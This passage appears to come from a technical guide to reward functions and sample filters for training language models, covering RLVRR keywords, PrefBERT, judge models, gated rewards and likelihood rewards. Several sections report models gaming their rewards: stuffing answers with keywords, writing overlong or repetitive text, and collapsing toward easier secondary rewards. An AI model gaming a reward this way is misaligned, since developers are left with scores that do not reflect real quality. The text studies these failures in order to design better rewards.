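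The independent measure has to be a different kind of measure from the one used in the filter. BLEU is a poor check on a ROUGE-L filter because copying and padding can raise both scores. Even a judge model may share the scorer's bias, as GPT-4 did when it rewarded overlong answers in the study by Li and colleagues. In that run, the model trained with a reward model was writing the maximum of 1,024 tokens by step 60, and its reward then levelled off. Blind comparisons by people are the safest check, but with 200 comparisons the margin of error is about seven percentage points, so only large changes can be detected.

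### A second gate for facts

The easiest repair is to keep the similarity threshold and add a second test. A short program can extract the numbers from a sample and reject it if any of them is missing from both the reference and the input. This would catch the earlier sample with 3,000 job cuts instead of 300. A similar test for names would catch invented people and companies.

Neither test catches a missing "not", or a sentence that says Jones sued Smith when Smith sued Jones, because every name and number still matches. A natural language inference model, which classifies whether one text supports, contradicts or has no bearing on another, can check for such contradictions by comparing each sentence of the sample with the reference. For a summary, the source document is a better comparison because the reference may leave out true details.

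Gates can also be wrong. The number test has to treat "300" and "three hundred" as equal and allow sensible rounding. A developer can measure a gate's errors on the labelled calibration samples. In the earlier example, a threshold of 0.5 accepted 24 good samples and 8 bad ones. If a gate then removed five of the bad samples and two of the good ones, precision would rise from 75% to 88% and yield would fall from 16% to 12.5%.

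A fact-checking gate can't recover a good paraphrase that the similarity score has already rejected, but it may allow a lower threshold. With the same error rates, a threshold of 0.3 would keep 31% of the samples at 67% precision with the gate, compared with 50% of the samples at 45% precision without it. That estimate is probably optimistic, because many bad samples with low scores are irrelevant or incomplete rather than factually wrong, and a fact check would accept them.

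With a graded reward, the developer has to decide how to combine the two tests. If the reward is the sum of the two scores, a false sample can still earn a high reward by being very similar. In *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) count secondary rewards only when the main reward passes a threshold. They trained software agents that work through a coding problem in many steps and then submit a solution. The main reward depended on the submission, and the secondary rewards depended on details such as correctly formatted steps.

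When they simply added the rewards, the share of problems for which the agent submitted anything fell from 47.6% to 1.4% within 100 training steps. They attribute this collapse to the model pursuing the easier rewards. With the gate, the share rose to 93.8% after 75 steps, then slipped to 80.6%. But the share of problems solved stayed at 0.2% throughout, so the gate prevented a collapse without making the agent better at its task. A gate also doesn't stop a model from exploiting the gated reward. The likelihood bonus that led to repetitive text was gated too, because a response had to pass a check on the prompt's explicit requirements to earn it.

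### Rewarding only the key content

Jiang and colleagues designed a reward that ignores most of the reference and compares only its important terms. They call it RLVRR, for reinforcement learning with verifiable reference-based rewards. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4o-mini reads the prompt and lists the key points that an answer must address.
2. For each key point, it picks out keywords of one or two words from the reference. Together these make up about 15% of the reference's text.
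3. During training, a program finds the keywords in each sample, keeping their order and any repetitions, and compares them with the keywords in the reference.
4. Other programs check the sample's style. GPT-4o-mini writes three to six short functions per reference beforehand, which test properties such as length, headings and lists, and it gives each a weight.
5. The reward is the average of the content score and the style score.

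The content score uses the longest common subsequence, as ROUGE-L does, but over keywords instead of all words. Let $K_m$ be the list of keywords for key point $m$ found in the sample, $K^*_m$ the list in the reference, and $M$ the number of key points. Then

$$r_{\text{content}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|\mathrm{LCS}(K_m, K^*_m)|}{\max(|K_m|, |K^*_m|)}.$$

Jiang and colleagues used three references per prompt and took the best score for each key point.

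Suppose a question asks why leaves turn yellow, and the reference contains the keywords "chlorophyll", "breaks down" and "carotenoids", in that order. A sample with the same keyword sequence scores 1, whatever words come between them. If the sample mentions "carotenoids" first, the common subsequence has two keywords and the score is 2/3. If it repeats the full sequence, three of its six keywords match and the score is 1/2, because repeating keywords increases the denominator.

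In a variant without this detail, Jiang and colleagues counted only the share of keywords that appeared anywhere in the sample. The 3-billion-parameter model's average score over five instruction-following tests fell from 31.1 to 17.8, slightly below the 18.1 it reached with no content reward. The model had learned to write very long answers that mentioned as many keywords as possible. The style checks, which can include length, did not prevent this, perhaps because the reward averaged the content and style scores, so a gain in one could offset a loss in the other.

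The complete method did better than the alternatives on all three models tested. Every run used GRPO with graded rewards and no acceptance threshold.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Extra time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVRR | 31.1 | 39.8 | 46.3 | 0.7% |
| Reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 | 44.3 | 8.3% |
| Rubric graded by GPT-4o-mini | 28.3 | 37.2 | 43.5 | 6.1% |
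| RLPR (likelihood of the reference) | 27.5 | 36.7 | 43.3 | 6.4% |

The last column gives the increase over random rewards for the smallest model. BLEU was as fast as RLVRR but scored 7 points lower on that model. Preparing the extra references, keywords and style checks for 10,000 prompts cost about $21 in GPT-4o-mini fees.

RLVRR kept its advantage with one reference instead of three, scoring 30.7. The choice of keywords mattered more. The score fell to 27.4 when a standard word-frequency formula chose the keywords rather than a language model, and to 27.0 when they were random. Removing the style checks lowered it to 28.3. By one measure, Self-BLEU, training left the answers about as varied as before, with a score of 24.0 compared with 23.9 for the reward model and 23.7 for Qwen's own instruction-trained version.

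RLVRR beat fine-tuning on 100,000 references by only 0.6 to 1.5 points, so a developer with plenty of good references would gain little from RLVRR on these tests. Four of the five tests also relied at least partly on GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, which may favour the style of references from a closely related model.

Keywords solve only part of the problem with wording. If "reduced deaths" is a keyword in the earlier drug example, the false sentence about increased deaths no longer gets credit for it, but neither does the true sentence that says fewer patients died. Keywords work better when a good answer almost has to include certain technical terms, names or dates than when it could be phrased in many ways.

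### A small trained scorer

To recognise paraphrases, a scorer has to be trained on examples that show which differences in wording matter. Li and colleagues trained one called PrefBERT, a language model with 150 million parameters. Each of its 19,000 training examples consisted of a reference, an answer and a quality rating $s$ from 1 to 5, which they rescaled to $(s-1)/4$. PrefBERT reads the reference and the answer together and outputs a number between 0 and 1. This makes a filtering threshold easy to interpret, since 0.75 corresponds to a predicted rating of 4, but Li and colleagues used the score only as a graded reward.

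In *Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, an earlier version of the same work, Liang, Li and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asked for a 66-word appeal to save the television series *The Exorcist*. One model wrote 688 words, mostly about why such a petition made no sense, and another wrote a suitable appeal in 58 words.

| Score | 688-word answer | 58-word answer |
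|---|---|---|
| Human rating, 1 to 5 | 1 | 4 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| BERTScore | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Reward model | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| PrefBERT | 0.45 | 0.82 |

A ROUGE-L threshold high enough to be useful would have rejected both answers, and BERTScore and the reward model scored the wrong one higher. This is a single example chosen to illustrate PrefBERT's strengths. A simple length check would also have rejected the long answer.

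The training results are more mixed. With PrefBERT as the reward, GPT-4's average rating of a 3-billion-parameter model rose from 3.59 to 3.98. Ratings from humans who did not know which model had written each answer rose from 3.21 to 3.36, compared with 3.31 for ROUGE-L. The overall figure of 3.36 is inconsistent with the averages for the three datasets, which lie between 3.5 and 3.6, so the true gain may be larger. But the same human evaluation gave PrefBERT an estimated win rate of 17.4% among seven models, practically the same as the 17.1% for ROUGE-L.

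Training also increased the share of answers in which PrefBERT's model used structured formatting, such as headings and lists, from 29% to 81%. Average length rose only moderately, from 194 to 258 words. Raters often found the formatted answers easier to read, but a developer should track formatting along with length.

PrefBERT is small enough to run on every sample, with about a twentieth of the parameters of the reward model in the same study. Its main drawback is that it needs rated examples that resemble the developer's own task. It also doesn't receive the prompt, so it can't be used to check whether an answer follows an instruction unless the reference happens to show it.

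### A model as judge

A general language model can compare a sample with a reference without special training. The developer gives it the prompt, the reference, the sample and instructions for scoring. A *rubric* makes those instructions specific to the prompt. For a refund email, it might require that the reply state the amount, give a date and apologise once. The model checks whether the sample meets each requirement, and the score is the share of requirements met, weighted if some matter more than others.

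Judging each requirement separately makes the score easier to audit, because a person can see which requirement a sample failed. It also lets samples use any wording. But someone has to write the rubrics or check the ones a model writes, and a sample can meet every requirement and still be bad in a way the list doesn't mention. Jiang and colleagues' rubric baseline scored slightly below the reward model, so the extra structure alone did not improve training. A judge also adds a model call for each sample, and it may favour long answers or give different scores on different runs.

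Salemi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Enhanced Self-Training for Long-Form Personalized Text Generation*, tested a judge in place of ROUGE or BLEU in a self-training filter. Their method, REST-PG, trains a model to write as a particular user would. The tasks were completing emails and writing abstracts, product reviews and longer posts on a topic. The model received a prompt and five of the user's earlier texts, and the reference was what the user actually wrote.

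The judge was Gemma 7B, a Google language model with 7 billion parameters. Its instructions defined scores of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10, where 1 meant the text was unrelated to the reference and 10 meant it matched perfectly. Salemi and colleagues took the score the judge gave the highest probability and divided it by 10. They set the threshold at 1.0, so only samples that scored 10 passed. With ROUGE-L, this threshold would have required an exact copy, but the judge could give a 10 to a text in different words.

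In each of three rounds, the smaller Gemma 2B wrote 32 samples per input. Salemi and colleagues kept at most ten that passed and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the starting model on them. The method is meant to weight each sample by its score, but at a threshold of 1.0 every accepted sample has the same score, so here it only filtered the samples.

In the full version of REST-PG, the model first summarises the user's preferences and writing style, then writes the text. The judge scores only the text. Before the first round, the smaller model learned from example summaries that Gemma 7B wrote with access to the reference.

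| Training | Average score over four tasks |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the users' own texts | 0.398 |
| The same, with generated reasoning | 0.391 |
| Self-training without reasoning | 0.427 |
| Self-training with reasoning (REST-PG) | 0.455 |

Self-training beat fine-tuning on the references both with and without reasoning. Reasoning helped only when combined with self-training. This fits the earlier finding that self-generated data is most useful when it contains something the references lack, in this case the steps that lead to a good text.

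However, the same kind of scorer selected the training data and evaluated the results. A model that learned to write what Gemma 7B rates highly would have scored higher even if users had liked its texts no better. To test the judge, Salemi and colleagues first had people choose the better text in 100 pairs, and the judge's scores matched their choices 73% of the time. These should have been easy pairs, because the two scores in each pair differed by at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then gave the model other users' texts instead of the right user's, and the scores fell steadily as the share of wrong profiles rose. So the judge measures something relevant, but the study did not have people compare the trained models, and all its results come from a single run.

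Salemi and colleagues tried between 8 and 128 samples per input in a single round, and 32 gave the best average on validation data. They suggest that larger numbers did worse because too much diversity among the accepted samples harms training. False accepts may be another reason. If the judge wrongly gives full marks to 1% of bad samples, an input the model can't handle has a 28% chance of contributing at least one bad example after 32 tries, and a 72% chance after 128.

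### Testing a scorer before training with it

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) found that a scorer can be good at picking the best of several samples, which is how developers often judge scorers, and still fail as a training reward. The paper compared two scorers for software agents. Using a scorer to pick one solution from several attempts raised the success rate by 4.7 percentage points with the first scorer and 4.5 with the second. When the scorers were used as rewards, training improved steadily with the first but collapsed with the second.

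Two other measurements showed the difference. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen good sample scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is chance. The second scorer's AUC was 0.095 lower than the first's. Calibration error is the average gap between the score and the actual success rate. If a scorer is well calibrated, about 90% of the samples it scores at 0.9 are good. The first scorer's calibration error was about a third of the second's.

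For a threshold filter, the AUC is probably the more important of the two, because no cutoff separates good and bad samples well if their scores overlap. Poor calibration matters less because the developer chooses the cutoff from labelled samples, so rescaling the scores wouldn't change which samples pass. With a graded reward, the size of the scores can also affect training. The calibration samples from the earlier threshold tables are enough to compute both numbers, for BLEU as well as for a judge.

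A judge that only answers yes or no can still provide a score. Shum and colleagues' scorer judges whether an attempt solved the problem, and its score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". With fewer than 5,000 training examples, its choices could get worse as the number of attempts grew, because a single bad attempt with a mistakenly high score can be chosen over all the others.

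### The likelihood of the reference

VeriFree, Zhou and colleagues' method described earlier, needs no separate scorer because its reward is the probability that the model itself assigns to the whole reference after reasoning. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the average probability of the reference's tokens.

The average is less sensitive than the product to a single unexpected word. Suppose a three-token reference has token probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. Raising the first to 0.05 makes the product five times as large, but raises the average only from 0.537 to 0.55. RLPR then subtracts the reference's average token probability without any reasoning, and sets negative results to zero. Under GRPO, subtracting the same number from every sample for a prompt doesn't change the advantages. Only setting negative results to zero can affect them, because it gives all unhelpful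 reasoning the same reward.

Yu and colleagues also drop prompts whose rewards vary too little to be informative. They filter by the spread of the rewards because, they note, it is hard to find one probability threshold that separates right from wrong answers on every prompt. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 reasoning questions outside mathematics and tested it on seven reasoning benchmarks. With RLPR, the model averaged 53.6, against 52.0 for a method that uses a trained checking model and 49.4 for VeriFree.

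Scoring each sample takes one pass through the model, which uses much less compute than generating text. The join between the reasoning and the inserted reference can cause problems, because a tokeniser may split the same characters differently depending on what follows. Zhou and colleagues had to cut the text in the middle of a marker to avoid this, and training became unstable when they didn't.

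Likelihood rewards also depend on one particular wording of the correct answer. When Zhou and colleagues added other correct forms of each answer, results on maths improved slightly. The effect is small with short answers, and VeriFree's training data contained only answers of fewer than seven tokens. *GeneralThinker* (2026) likewise applies the method to a final answer in a marked box. It uses the log-likelihood of the correct answer because a pass/fail check gives so little information.

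Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that on long answers, RLPR's average-probability reward made the reasoning almost disappear, as the log-probability reward had. The models also predicted the references slightly less well than after ordinary fine-tuning. Penalties that kept the reasoning long made the results worse. They mention JEPO, a related method, as an exception because it eventually overtook fine-tuning on long answers, but its developers trained for about ten times as long.

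These methods are unsuitable for filtering finished summaries or explanations because they score the reasoning rather than the text the model wrote. Filtering by the likelihood of the model's own answer doesn't work either, as the repetitive responses in the earlier experiment showed.

### Which rule suits which task

It is sensible to start with the simplest rule that suits the task and replace it only if the labelled samples show too many errors. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026), for example, still uses plain overlap to train models on poetry and meeting data, with a graded reward of 0.6 times token F1 plus 0.4 times ROUGE-L. Overlap suits the meeting data better than the poetry, because two good poems on the same subject may share almost no wording.

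The recommendations below combine the experimental results with the known weaknesses of each measure. No study has compared all these rules as filters on the same tasks.

| Task | Rule to start with | What to add or watch |
|---|---|---|
| Maths and short factual answers | Exact match on the final answer, with normalisation and aliases | A likelihood reward if matches are rare and the model reasons first |
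| Code | Run the project's tests | A trained scorer if the tests are missing or unreliable |
| Translation | BLEU or chrF, with thresholds by length | Gates for numbers and names |
| Summaries | ROUGE-L against several references | A contradiction check against the source document |
| Technical explanations | Keywords from the reference, in order | Length, and correct paraphrases among the rejected samples |
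| General instructions | The best one or two samples per prompt, scored against strong references | A judge with a rubric if overlap doesn't separate good from bad |
| Paraphrasing and rewriting | A trained scorer or judge for meaning | An upper limit on overlap with the input |
| Creative or personal writing | A judge that compares the sample with the reference | Variety, and blind ratings by people |
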